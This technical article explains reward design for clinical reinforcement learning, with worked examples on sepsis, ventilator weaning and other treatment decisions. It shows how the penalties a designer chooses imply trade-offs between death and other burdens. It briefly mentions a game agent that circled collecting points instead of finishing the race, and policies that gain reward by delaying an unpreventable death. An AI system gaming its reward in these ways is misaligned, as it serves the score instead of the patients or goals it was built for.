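# Reward design for clinical reinforcement learning: penalties for rare catastrophes and weights inferred from clinicians' decisions

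## How treatment policies are learned from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making a series of decisions whose effects may appear only much later. It produces a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. By 2018 researchers had proposed such policies for mechanical ventilation, sepsis and schizophrenia (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*). The method needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each step or outcome of a patient's course. Hospital records do not contain one, so someone has to write it. The best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected total reward.

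Sepsis is the usual test case. In sepsis, the body responds to an infection in a way that damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. Besides antibiotics, doctors give fluids into a vein and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and can cause organs to fail. The right amounts differ between patients and change from hour to hour, so the problem attracts researchers who study sequential decisions.

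### One patient in four-hour steps

Researchers divide each patient's stay into windows of equal length, usually four hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) traces this convention to the AI Clinician, a sepsis system published in 2018. The table follows an invented patient through four windows.

| Hour | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | SOFA score | Fluid over the next 4 hours | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | Reward |
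|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 4.2 | 9 | 1,200 mL | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 3.6 | 9 | 600 mL | 0.10 | 0 |
| 8 | 68 | 2.3 | 8 | 300 mL | 0.05 | 0 |
| 12 | 74 | 1.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | +100 (survives) |

Her measurements at a given hour make up the state. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, among other causes, so doctors watch for it to fall. The SOFA score grades six organ systems (brain, lungs, kidneys, liver, circulation and clotting) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher totals for worse failure. An expert panel revised the score in 2025. According to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, the new version keeps the six organs and the 0-to-4 grades but moves some thresholds. Earlier research on treatment policies used the original.

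Real states hold far more than three measurements. Gottesman and colleagues worked with 47 features per patient, and Sun and Tang used a neural network to condense 38 features and the patient's earlier history into 128 numbers. The way researchers condense a history can greatly change the learned policy. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the state and learned a policy. When they repeated the process from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26 percent of treatment choices.

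The action is the treatment given in a window. Sun and Tang divide fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions. For a four-hour window, their fluid levels are none, under 500 mL, 500 to 1,000 mL, 1,000 to 2,000 mL, and 2,000 mL or more. Their vasopressor levels have cut-offs at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The patient therefore receives the middle level of both at hour 4. Her move from the state at hour 4 to the state at hour 8 is a transition. Transitions are probabilistic, because another patient in the same state and on the same doses might have got worse. The probabilities are unknown, but the records contain transitions sampled from them.

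Her rewards follow Sun and Tang's scheme, in which survival earns 100 and everything else earns 0. A reward given once, at the end of the course, is called a terminal reward. A designer could also add an intermediate reward at each step, such as one point for each one-point drop in the SOFA score.

The return is the sum of all her rewards after discounting. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each later step multiplies the reward by it once more:

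return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃

With γ at 0.99, the value Sun and Tang used for learning, her return is 100 × 0.99³, or 97.0. γ determines how much a death next week weighs in a decision made today. Suppose a stay lasts 13 steps, the average that Gottesman and colleagues report, and the only reward is 100 for survival. With γ at 0.99, that survival is worth 88.6 at the first decision. At 0.7, which _Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models_ (2026) uses to stress short-term effects, it would be worth 1.4. The discount also applies per step, not per hour. If researchers divide the same 52 hours into one-hour steps and keep γ at 0.99, the value of survival at the first decision drops from 88.6 to 59.9.

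### How an algorithm compares treatments

Choosing a dose at hour 4 requires an estimate of the long-run outcome of each of the 25 options. This estimate is the action value, Q(s,a), which is the expected return if doctors give treatment a in state s and follow the policy from then on. Once the algorithm has estimated Q for every state and treatment, the policy is to pick the treatment with the highest Q in each state.

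Many algorithms arrive at Q by repeated correction. They rely on a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, by which the value of acting now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the standard update, known as Q-learning:

new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s,a)]

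Here α, the learning rate, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. In the worked example, suppose the current Q for the patient's treatment at hour 4 is 70. The step brought a reward of 0 and led to the state at hour 8, where the best of the 25 treatments currently has a Q of 82. The target for the update is therefore 0 + 0.99 × 82 = 81.2, which is 11.2 above the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of that distance, to about 71.1. At the last step there is no next state, so the target is the final reward of 100 points. Over thousands of stays, these updates carry the final reward backward, one step at a time, to the decisions made in the first hours.

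Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the algorithm's estimates provably converge to the right values if they are kept in a table, every treatment comes up in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate is suitable. Patient records come nowhere near covering every treatment in every state that often.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

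Clinical reinforcement learning is almost always offline, which means researchers learn a policy from a fixed set of past records without trying any new treatment. Hospitals cannot give random doses to people with sepsis to see what follows, the way a game-playing program can try an occasional odd move over millions of games.

Most of those records come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, through the public database MIMIC. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a version covering 38,597 adults whom the hospital treated in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. It includes roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, notes and dates of death. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008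 and 2022 and records deaths up to a year after discharge. Researchers still use both versions. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) draws 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, while *medR* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV with one-hour steps.

How rare death is in these data depends partly on which deaths researchers count. Gottesman and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days of admission and found a mortality of 21 percent. Sun and Tang checked whether the patient was alive at discharge or at the end of a record of at most 80 hours, and patients died in 5.9 percent of their 18,377 stays. The studies also selected patients differently, but a penalty for death would still apply to quite different events in the two cases.

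Patient records show only what happened under the treatments that doctors chose, and some kinds of patients almost always get the same treatment. Nearly everyone with a very high SOFA score gets aggressive treatment, and many of them die anyway. Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard algorithm, given such data, tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients, which makes little clinical sense. It did so because the estimates for aggressive treatment were low, since the patients were so ill, and there were almost no untreated patients whose outcomes could lower the estimate for no treatment.

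The update rule makes this problem worse because it always uses the highest Q in the next state. If doctors never gave one of the 25 treatments to anyone resembling the patient at hour 8, its Q is a guess, and a guess of 95 would replace the better-supported 82 and then spread to earlier steps. Several algorithms guard against this by restricting which treatments can be chosen. Sun and Tang, for example, excluded any treatment if the probability that doctors would choose it for patients in a similar state was below a threshold. The drawback is that the resulting policy can only recombine choices doctors already make.

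A related difficulty is confounding. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment will look harmful unless the state captures how sick they were. No one can prove from the data that it does. Gottesman and colleagues leave that judgment to clinicians who know what doctors at the bedside were reacting to.

### Judging a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a learned policy would perform before anyone tries it on patients, using records of patients whose doctors were not following that policy. A common method, importance weighting, gives more weight to past patients whose treatments the new policy would probably have chosen. A patient's weight is calculated by dividing the new policy's probability of each treatment by the doctors' probability of it, then multiplying these ratios over all steps.

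Here is a worked example with three invented patients, two steps each, and 100 points for survival.

| Patient | Doctors' probabilities of the treatments given | New policy's probabilities | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88 | survived |
| B | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | died |
| C | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 | survived |

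Two of the three patients survived under the doctors' care, for an average of 66.7 points. The weighted average for the new policy is (288 + 0 + 60) / 3.68, or 94.6, but this apparent improvement depends heavily on patient A, who carries 78 percent of the weight. If she had died, the estimate would have been 16.3. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 1.6 patients instead of three. Dividing by the number of patients instead of the total weight removes a bias but gives 116 points, more than any patient can score. On real sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found estimates of this kind outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude.

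If a policy prescribes exactly one treatment in each state, a single disagreement with the doctors reduces a patient's weight to zero, so the number of patients with any weight falls quickly as stays get longer. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients kept any weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even under a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state, only 167 patients kept any weight. In one comparison, a policy of never treating anyone was rated best, because the only patients whose care matched it were those whom doctors had seen no need to treat.

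Larger registries have not solved the problem of small effective samples. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an effective sample of about 94 people from 44,894 stroke patients, or 0.21 percent. Sun and Tang got a larger effective sample by selecting policies partly for its size. A policy they learned and tested on four-hour steps had an effective sample of about 162 patients and an estimated survival of 94.9 percent, against 94.1 percent for the doctors. The confidence interval ran from 92.5 to 96.7 percent, so the policy may be slightly better than the doctors or slightly worse.

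Fitted Q-evaluation, one of the other estimators, avoids importance weights by learning a separate Q-function for the policy under test, but its accuracy depends on how well that Q-function fits. All of these methods estimate how much reward a policy would collect, so they don't show whether the designer rewarded the wrong thing.

### Who supplies the score

Medicine has no built-in score, unlike chess and Go, whose rules define winning. Patients want to survive, keep their faculties, avoid pain and go home, and a designer has to turn some part of this into numbers. Even in games, designers can go wrong when they substitute a score of their own. Riachi and colleagues describe a racing game in which the designers rewarded points collected along the track. The program learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

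The numbers in a reward imply trade-offs between outcomes that may not be apparent. Rhee's standard reward for stroke patients, which Rhee describes as typical practice in the field, uses the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms through 5 for severe disability to 6 for death. The reward is minus one-sixth of the score, with a further 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. Full recovery therefore earns 0.10, severe disability −0.83 and death −1.30. The step from death to severe disability is worth 0.47, and the step from severe disability to full recovery is worth 0.93. For a policy that maximizes this reward, one full recovery from severe disability counts as much as saving two patients from death but leaving them severely disabled. Some people would accept that exchange and others would find it appalling, and stroke records cannot settle the disagreement.

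Designers must decide how large the penalty for a catastrophe such as death should be, relative to everything else in the sum. They may be able to infer it from clinicians' decisions instead of choosing it themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed decisions and infers a reward function that would make them optimal or nearly so. In intensive care, this would mean using the doses doctors chose to infer how much weight they give to death, blood pressure or the burden of treatment.

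Researchers have proposed five ways to set the reward values. The first is to reward only survival. The second adds rewards for improvements in physiology along the way, such as a falling lactate or SOFA score. The third handles catastrophes separately from the weighted sum, for example by limiting the risk of death. The fourth uses IRL to infer the weights from clinicians' decisions, and the fifth is to ask clinicians and patients directly what they value.

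## How the value placed on death can take over a policy

A reward function puts deaths, ventilator days and drops in blood pressure on one scale, so it implies an exchange rate, the number of ventilator days that offset one death. Designers rarely state this rate, but anyone can calculate it from the rewards. A rate that is too low makes the learned policy insensitive to differences in mortality. If the rate is too high, mortality outweighs everything else, and because deaths are rare, the policy can then depend on a chance difference of a few deaths in the records.

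### When to take a patient off the ventilator

Doctors have to decide when a patient recovering on a mechanical ventilator can breathe without it. Waiting longer means more days on the ventilator and a growing risk of lung infection, but the patient may get worse if doctors remove it too soon. In an example with invented numbers, removing the ventilator now instead of waiting saves one group of patients two ventilator days per patient on average and raises their risk of death from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. The designer subtracts 1 point for each ventilator day and adds a terminal reward for survival or death. The survival-death gap, D, is the reward for survival minus the reward for death, so if survival earns 15 and death earns −15, D is 30.

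advantage of earlier removal = 2 − (0.015 − 0.010) × D = 2 − 0.005D

Earlier removal is the better choice as long as D is below 400. At 400 the two choices tie, because removing the ventilator early in 200 such patients would save 400 ventilator days, but one more patient would die. Since each ventilator day carries a penalty of 1 point, D is also the number of ventilator days that together carry the same penalty as one death.

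| D | Points for days saved | Points lost to added risk of death | Advantage of earlier removal | Better choice | Added risk of death that would offset two ventilator days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 0.15 | +1.85 | remove early | 6.7 percentage points (1 in 15) |
| 400 | 2 | 2 | 0 | tie | 0.5 percentage points (1 in 200) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 | −3 | wait | 0.2 percentage points (1 in 500) |
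| 100,000 | 2 | 500 | −498 | wait | 0.002 percentage points (1 in 50,000) |

With rewards of +15 and −15, which look large beside 1 point per day, the best policy removes the ventilator early even if doing so kills one extra patient in 16. The designer may never have considered that trade and might reject it if they saw it.

With D at 100,000, ventilator days affect the choice only if the two risks of death are within 0.002 percentage points of each other. The policy would accept up to 100,000 extra ventilator days, or 274 years, to prevent one death. Someone who puts survival before everything else might endorse this trade, but the same D would also outweigh every other burden in the sum, including ones that patients care about a great deal.

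The threshold of 400 applies only to this group of patients. If early removal raised the risk of death from 10 to 15 percent in a sicker group and still saved two days, the threshold would be 40. With D at 100, the policy would wait to remove the ventilator in the sicker group, where early removal has an advantage of −3, and remove it early in the healthier group, where the advantage is +1.5. The same D can therefore dominate decisions for high-risk patients and have almost no effect on decisions for low-risk patients. That is reasonable if D is right, but a designer who tests a reward only on very sick patients may not notice how little the penalty affects decisions for healthier ones.

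Discounting also changes the exchange rate, because it shrinks the terminal reward more than the earlier points for ventilator days. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a gap of 1,000 is worth less than 400 once the end is 92 steps away, and the best choice in the example switches from waiting to early removal even though the reward function is unchanged. Those 92 steps cover about 15 days if each step is four hours, but less than four days if each is one hour.

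When rewards are discounted, it also matters whether death earns a negative reward or zero. Without discounting, +15 for survival and −15 for death lead to the same choices as 30 and 0, because the second scheme just adds 15 points for every patient. With discounting, a penalty of −15 shrinks the later death comes, so a policy gets a higher return by postponing a death that it cannot prevent. Giving death a reward of 0, as Sun and Tang did, removes this incentive because discounting leaves 0 unchanged.

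### Rare deaths and noisy estimates

So far the example has taken the two risks of death as known. In practice an algorithm has to estimate them from records, and rare events are hard to estimate. Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients whose doctors removed the ventilator early and 1,000 whose doctors waited. On average, 15 people in the early group and 10 in the other would die. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is

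√(0.015 × 0.985 / 1,000 + 0.010 × 0.990 / 1,000) = 0.0050

or 0.5 percentage points. This is as large as the difference itself. The saving in ventilator days is much easier to estimate because every patient contributes to it. If ventilator days vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the two-day saving is about 0.2 days.

The combined score multiplies the added risk of death, the more uncertain of the two estimates, by D. At D = 1,000, that risk lowers the score for early removal by 5 points, with a standard error of 5 points, while the days saved raise it by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.2. Waiting is the better choice at this D, but early removal would score higher in about a quarter of data sets of this size.

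A study would need about 7,700 patients per action to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.015 × 0.985 + 0.010 × 0.990) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

With 25 possible actions, this comes to more than 190,000 patients in the same clinical situation, almost three times as many as MIMIC-IV covers across all situations. Sun and Tang's data included about 1,080 deaths, or 43 per action if doctors had used all 25 equally often and each stay had contained a single decision. Algorithms need fewer patients because they pool similar states, but this requires assuming that a treatment affects mortality similarly across those states.

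A larger penalty cannot make up for missing data. Suppose early removal carries no added risk, and 1.0 percent of patients die either way. Early removal is then better at every D, because it saves two days. With 1,000 patients per action and D at 30, an algorithm would practically never get this wrong, because the early group would need at least 67 more deaths than the other group by chance. At D = 1,000, three extra deaths are enough, and the algorithm would wrongly recommend waiting in about 30 percent of data sets. At D = 100,000, one extra death is enough, and the error rate rises to about 46 percent, which is close to chance, even though the records clearly show that early removal saves two days.

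More options make this worse, because a policy picks the treatment with the highest estimated value. If 25 treatments all had a true mortality of 1.0 percent and 1,000 patients each, the one with the fewest deaths would have four or five on average instead of ten. At D = 1,000, chance alone would make this treatment look better than it is by more than 5 points, or five ventilator days. Q-learning then carries such an overestimate backward to earlier decisions.

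The penalty D also multiplies any error from confounding, which adding patients would not remove. If doctors mostly remove ventilators early from patients who look well, early removal may seem safer than it is. If this biases the estimated risk of death by 0.5 percentage points, the comparison shifts by 0.15 reward points at D = 30, by 5 at D = 1,000 and by 500 at D = 100,000. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the risk of death would remove D from the calculation, but someone would still have to estimate the risk.

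### Exchange rates in three recent studies

Published rewards imply exchange rates that their designers seldom discuss. The rates below are worked examples calculated from those rewards, before discounting unless otherwise noted.

*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that recommends ranges for body temperature and blood pressure every two hours during the first 72 hours of intensive care. The policy earns 50 points if the patient is alive after 28 days and loses 50 if the patient has died. At each step, it also earns 0.3 points for each point the patient's SOFA score falls and loses 0.3 for each point it rises. The difference between survival and death is therefore 100 points, equivalent to a change of about 333 points in SOFA score, on a scale that has only 24.

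The changes in SOFA from step to step add up to the total change over the stay. A patient who went from the worst possible score to the best would earn 7.2 points, about a fourteenth of the value of one death. A more realistic drop of 3 points earns 0.9, which a rise of 0.9 percentage points in the risk of death would cancel. Differences of this size are hard to detect in these data. Even if researchers split the 2,198 training patients into just two equal groups, the standard error of the difference in 28-day mortality would be about 1.6 percentage points, or 1.6 reward points. The intermediate reward may still help an algorithm learn by providing earlier feedback, but it has little effect on which outcomes count as good.

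Zhang and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. Over 36 steps, this discounting reduces the gap at the first decision from 100 to about 70, which still equals 234 SOFA points.

The exchange rate also provides a check on the benefit they report. They estimate an average return of 29.0 points for the learned policy and 27.1 for clinicians. With a gap of 70 to 100 points between survival and death, that difference of 1.9 points corresponds to two or three fewer deaths per 100 patients. But their estimated survival rates of 88.0 and 81.1 percent, which come from a separately fitted relationship between return and survival, imply almost seven fewer. For both comparisons to hold, the total change in SOFA would have to be about 10 points worse under the learned policy, which is hardly plausible, so the smaller benefit fits the reward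 better.

### Kidney injury and low blood pressure in surgery

The same method applies to catastrophes other than death. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026), Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues used records of 50,021 operations to learn doses of fluids and vasopressors for every 15 minutes of surgery. The reward is 15 points if the patient has no acute kidney injury within three days and −15 if there is one. Each 15-minute interval with low blood pressure subtracts 1.75 points. A kidney injury therefore lowers the total by 30 points, as much as about 17 intervals, or a little over four hours, of low blood pressure. An average operation in these data lasts about 16 intervals, so a patient with low pressure throughout would lose 28 points, almost as many as for a kidney injury.

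This calculation assumes that each patient receives the 15 or −15 once, which Adiyeke and colleagues do not clearly state. They mention trying a version that gave this reward only at the end of surgery, which suggests that their main version may have given it at every interval. In that case, the gap between the two outcomes over an average operation would be 480 points, and one kidney injury would equal about 274 intervals of low pressure. Readers who assume the wrong version could therefore misjudge the exchange rate by a factor of 16.

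The difference affects what the policy is trained to prevent. In the development data, kidney injury followed 12 percent of operations with low blood pressure and 10 percent of those without. If low pressure caused the whole difference, the penalty for the added risk would be 0.6 points under the single-reward reading. The penalty for one interval of low pressure is 1.75 points, nearly three times as large, so the policy would be trained mostly to avoid low pressure itself, and kidney protection would be secondary. Under the other reading, the penalty for the added risk would be 9.6 points, more than the penalty for five intervals of low pressure, and kidney protection would be a much larger part of the training objective.

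This reward does not include death. About 2 percent of the patients died within 30 days, and the researchers excluded those who died within 24 hours of surgery. Deaths influence a policy that maximizes the reward only to the extent that they are associated with kidney injury or low blood pressure.

### When a long stay costs more than dying

In *Can one-step reinforcement learning guide optimal timing for PEG and tracheostomy*, Babel, Vanderpool and colleagues (2025) use a reward with a small penalty for death. They studied when to place a feeding tube through the wall of the abdomen (a PEG) and when to perform a tracheostomy, which makes an opening in the windpipe for breathing, in 263 patients with severe brain injuries at one Florida hospital. Survival adds 5 points and death subtracts 10. Each day in the hospital subtracts 1 point, and each day in intensive care subtracts 1 more. The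 reward also includes terms for readmission, pneumonia and the time until a patient can eat or breathe without a tube.

The 15-point gap between survival and death equals the penalty for 15 hospital days. From the mortality and hospital-day terms alone, a patient who dies on day 5 scores −15, while one who goes home on day 30 scores −25. The penalty for intensive care would often widen this difference, because each intensive-care day subtracts 2 points in total. The readmission term makes the problem worse because it adds 5 points if a patient does not return to the hospital, and the published scheme makes no exception for patients who died.

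In the study, patients who received a feeding tube in the first week had shorter stays and fewer complications than those who received it later, but patients who received it after two weeks had 67 percent lower odds of death than the first-week group. The learned values were still highest for early placement, at −295 points for the first week, −505 for the second and −536 for later. Under this reward, a 10-percentage-point difference in mortality changes the average score by only 1.5 points, the same as a day and a half in the hospital.

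Early placement may still be the better choice. Patients had to live long enough to receive a late tube, which makes late placement look safer than it is. The late group also had less severe injuries on average, and Babel and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured severity and timing could have biased the comparison. But even if late placement did save lives, those lives would barely affect this reward.

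They ran two tests of how much their conclusions depend on the reward values. In one, they scaled all rewards up and down by 50 percent and found that the ranking of early, standard and late placement did not change, but scaling every reward by the same factor can never change the ranking. If every reward grows by half, the three values for feeding tubes become −443, −758 and −805, in the same order as before. Scaling also leaves every exchange rate unchanged, so the test cannot show whether death should count for more.

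The other test varied one reward at a time. For feeding tubes, the penalty for each day before a patient could eat had the largest effect, changing the difference between the two best timings by 28.7 points. The reward for survival changed it by 8.1. The difference was 210 points, so neither change came close to reversing the ranking. For tracheostomy, the penalty for each day before doctors removed the tube changed a difference of 86 points by 43.9. Babel and colleagues conclude that their recommendations are somewhat robust to reasonable changes in the values. However, they tested only values they considered plausible and did not look for the value of death at which the recommendation would change.

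The same problem can arise outside brain injury. If a reward function subtracts points every day and the deductions stop at death, a patient who dies early can score higher than one who recovers slowly. A designer can prevent this by making the penalty for death, D, larger than the most a survivor could lose in daily deductions. With 2 points subtracted per intensive-care day and stays of up to 60 days, D would have to exceed 120. But a value chosen for this reason could be far from anyone's view of how bad death is compared with a day in intensive care.

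Researchers sometimes reuse reward values from earlier studies. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its reward for a simulated tumor from earlier work by Moreau and colleagues. The reward adds 0.00001 points for each cancer cell killed and subtracts 0.00005 for each healthy cell killed and 0.0025 for each gray of radiation dose. Killing one healthy cell therefore offsets killing five cancer cells, and one gray offsets killing 250. If a later study uses the same values for a tumor of a different size, one gray still offsets 250 cancer cells, but the dose term counts for more or less in the total because the number of cells has changed.

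### The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

Complaints about such numbers go back at least to the simulated cancer trial in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009). In the simulation, 1,000 virtual patients received chemotherapy every month for six months. A higher dose shrank the tumor but made the patient sicker. The reward was −60 for death and 15 for a cure, with further terms for changes in wellness and tumor size. Zhao and colleagues said they set a high penalty for death because overall survival is the main outcome in most late-stage drug trials.

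This is a reason to set a high penalty, but not to choose 60 over 30 or 600. With these values, four cures offset one death. Counting only cures and deaths, a dose that raised the chance of a cure by 20 percentage points and the risk of death by 5 would break even. With a penalty of 600, the same dose would lower the expected reward by 27.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, called −60 "a rather arbitrary number". They argued that such a numerical reward is extremely hard to specify in medicine and will always be open to debate. They counted four thresholds and eight scores in the cancer reward, and noted that Zhao and colleagues had themselves observed that these values strongly influenced the results.

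The alternative proposed by Fürnkranz and colleagues uses no numerical rewards. An algorithm compares two simulated courses of treatment and ranks the one in which the patient survives higher. If the patient survives in both, it ranks one course higher only if that course is at least as good on both toxicity and final tumor size. It leaves the courses unranked if one has less toxicity and the other a smaller tumor, or if the patient dies in both. For each pair of doses, the researchers simulated ten pairs of courses and recorded a preference only if one dose ranked higher significantly more often. In a test on 200 new virtual patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than four fixed doses and a random one. They did not report a comparison with the policy learned from the −60 reward, so the experiment shows that a policy can be learned without numerical rewards but not that this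 works better.

When deaths are rare, counting wins can give death very little weight, even if survival is ranked first. In the ventilator example, suppose that everyone taken off early spends fewer days on the machine. If an algorithm compares one early patient with one who waited, the early patient wins whenever she survives, which happens 98.5 percent of the time. Early removal would therefore win almost every comparison, regardless of how bad death is. Most samples of ten pairs would not contain a single death. The cancer simulation avoided this problem because deaths were common. A patient with the average starting tumor size and toxicity, both 1, would have about a 13 percent risk of dying within a month.

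*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with a rare benefit. One policy has a 10 percent chance of earning 1 point and otherwise earns nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average reward but loses 90 percent of the comparisons. The paper also proves that such comparisons can run in a circle, with one policy usually beating a second, the second a third, and the third the first, so that no policy is best. Its method assumes that the policy with the higher expected reward wins more often, and by a margin that grows with the difference in expected reward. This assumption restores the information about size that a count of wins discards. For a rare death, someone would again have to judge how much worse death is than the alternatives.

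A designer can also postpone that judgment. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) developed algorithms that work with several reward functions at once and find all the treatments that no other treatment dominates. In the ventilator example, both choices would remain, because early removal is better for ventilator days and waiting is better for survival. Clinicians could then see that the decision depends on whether they consider one death worse than 400 ventilator days, which is easier to decide than an exact value for D. A designer might also infer the answer from their past decisions, since a doctor who knows these risks and removes the ventilator early is acting as if D were below 400.

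## The view that survival alone should be rewarded

The simplest reward function assigns one value if a patient lives and a lower value if the patient dies. Its supporters argue that patients care most about survival and that researchers try to improve it in trials of sepsis treatments. The reward also excludes proxies for health, such as blood pressure, that a policy could improve without helping the patient.

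*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gives a clinical version of this argument. Doctors often give extra fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, although too much fluid can harm organs later. Experienced clinicians remind their juniors that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. The paper cites trials on blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation as evidence that better short-term physiology can lead to worse survival. The evidence for blood pressure is weaker, since the paper also acknowledges that trials comparing different targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality. But even a null result supports the argument, because a policy rewarded for reaching the higher target would be rewarded without improving survival. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning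 in healthcare* (Gottesman, Komorowski and others, 2019) also warns that rewarding blood pressure alone may neglect long-term effects.

### The AI Clinician

The founding example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used data from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after. They assigned each four-hour window of measurements to one of 750 states and added two end states, death and discharge. The actions were the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99. Nothing else affected the reward.

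The researchers counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the highest expected return. They built 500 such models from different random selections of the data and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy generally used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17 percent of the time and would have received them 30 percent of the time under the policy.

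Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to those the policy recommended. This is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found similar patterns for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the doses of patients who survive.

Other researchers have since retrained the AI Clinician with safety penalties. The original reward depends only on whether the patient survives, which makes its values unusually easy to interpret.

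### What a value says about mortality

Without discounting, if p is a patient's risk of death, the expected return is

value = 100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 100(1 − 2p)

A value of 60 therefore means a 20 percent risk of death, and a rise of 2 points means that risk falls by 1 percentage point. More generally, if the reward is a for survival and a − D for death, the value is a − Dp, where p is the risk of death. As long as D is positive, the treatment with the lowest risk of death has the highest value. Rewards of +1 and −1 lead to the same policy as +100 and −100, so the designer does not have to decide how bad death is. The size of D matters only if the reward includes other terms, such as ventilator days, or if the algorithm discounts future rewards.

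Most algorithms discount future rewards, so converting between value and mortality must also account for the length of the stay. Gottesman and colleagues used this conversion to check their own estimates. With a discount factor of 0.95, 13 steps and 21 percent mortality, the doctors' policy should have a value of about 30, which matches their estimate. Using a model of the patients' transitions, they estimated the learned policy's value at about 50, which would require zero mortality. An estimate of 70 would require both zero mortality and stays about half as long.

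The same check works on the AI Clinician. The average course in the Boston data was 14.42 steps, so discounting multiplies the final reward by about 0.865. The doctors' value of 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of 17 percent, close to the 16.4 percent that the test hospitals recorded, and the policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to just over 1 percent. If the estimate relied mostly on patients with short stays, discounting reduced the reward less and the implied mortality is higher, but even with no discounting it is only about 8 percent. It is hard to believe that a policy that only changed the doses of two familiar treatments would have cut deaths by at least half, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed.

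Jeter and colleagues (2019) also questioned these estimates. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this happened because the patients whose treatment matched such a policy were healthier. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. The AI Clinician's estimate could still depend on some other unusual group of patients.

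They also answered a question about whether their model fits the data by simulating 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47 percent, against 22.5 percent in the records. The match shows that the model reproduces average outcomes under ordinary care. It is little evidence of the model's accuracy for treatments that doctors seldom choose, and in 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5 percent of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one.

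### Discounting and the timing of death

The longest period in the AI Clinician's data is 72 hours, or 18 four-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death 18 steps away counts as 100 × 0.99¹⁸, or 83.5 points, instead of 100. The 16.5-point difference is enough to change some decisions.

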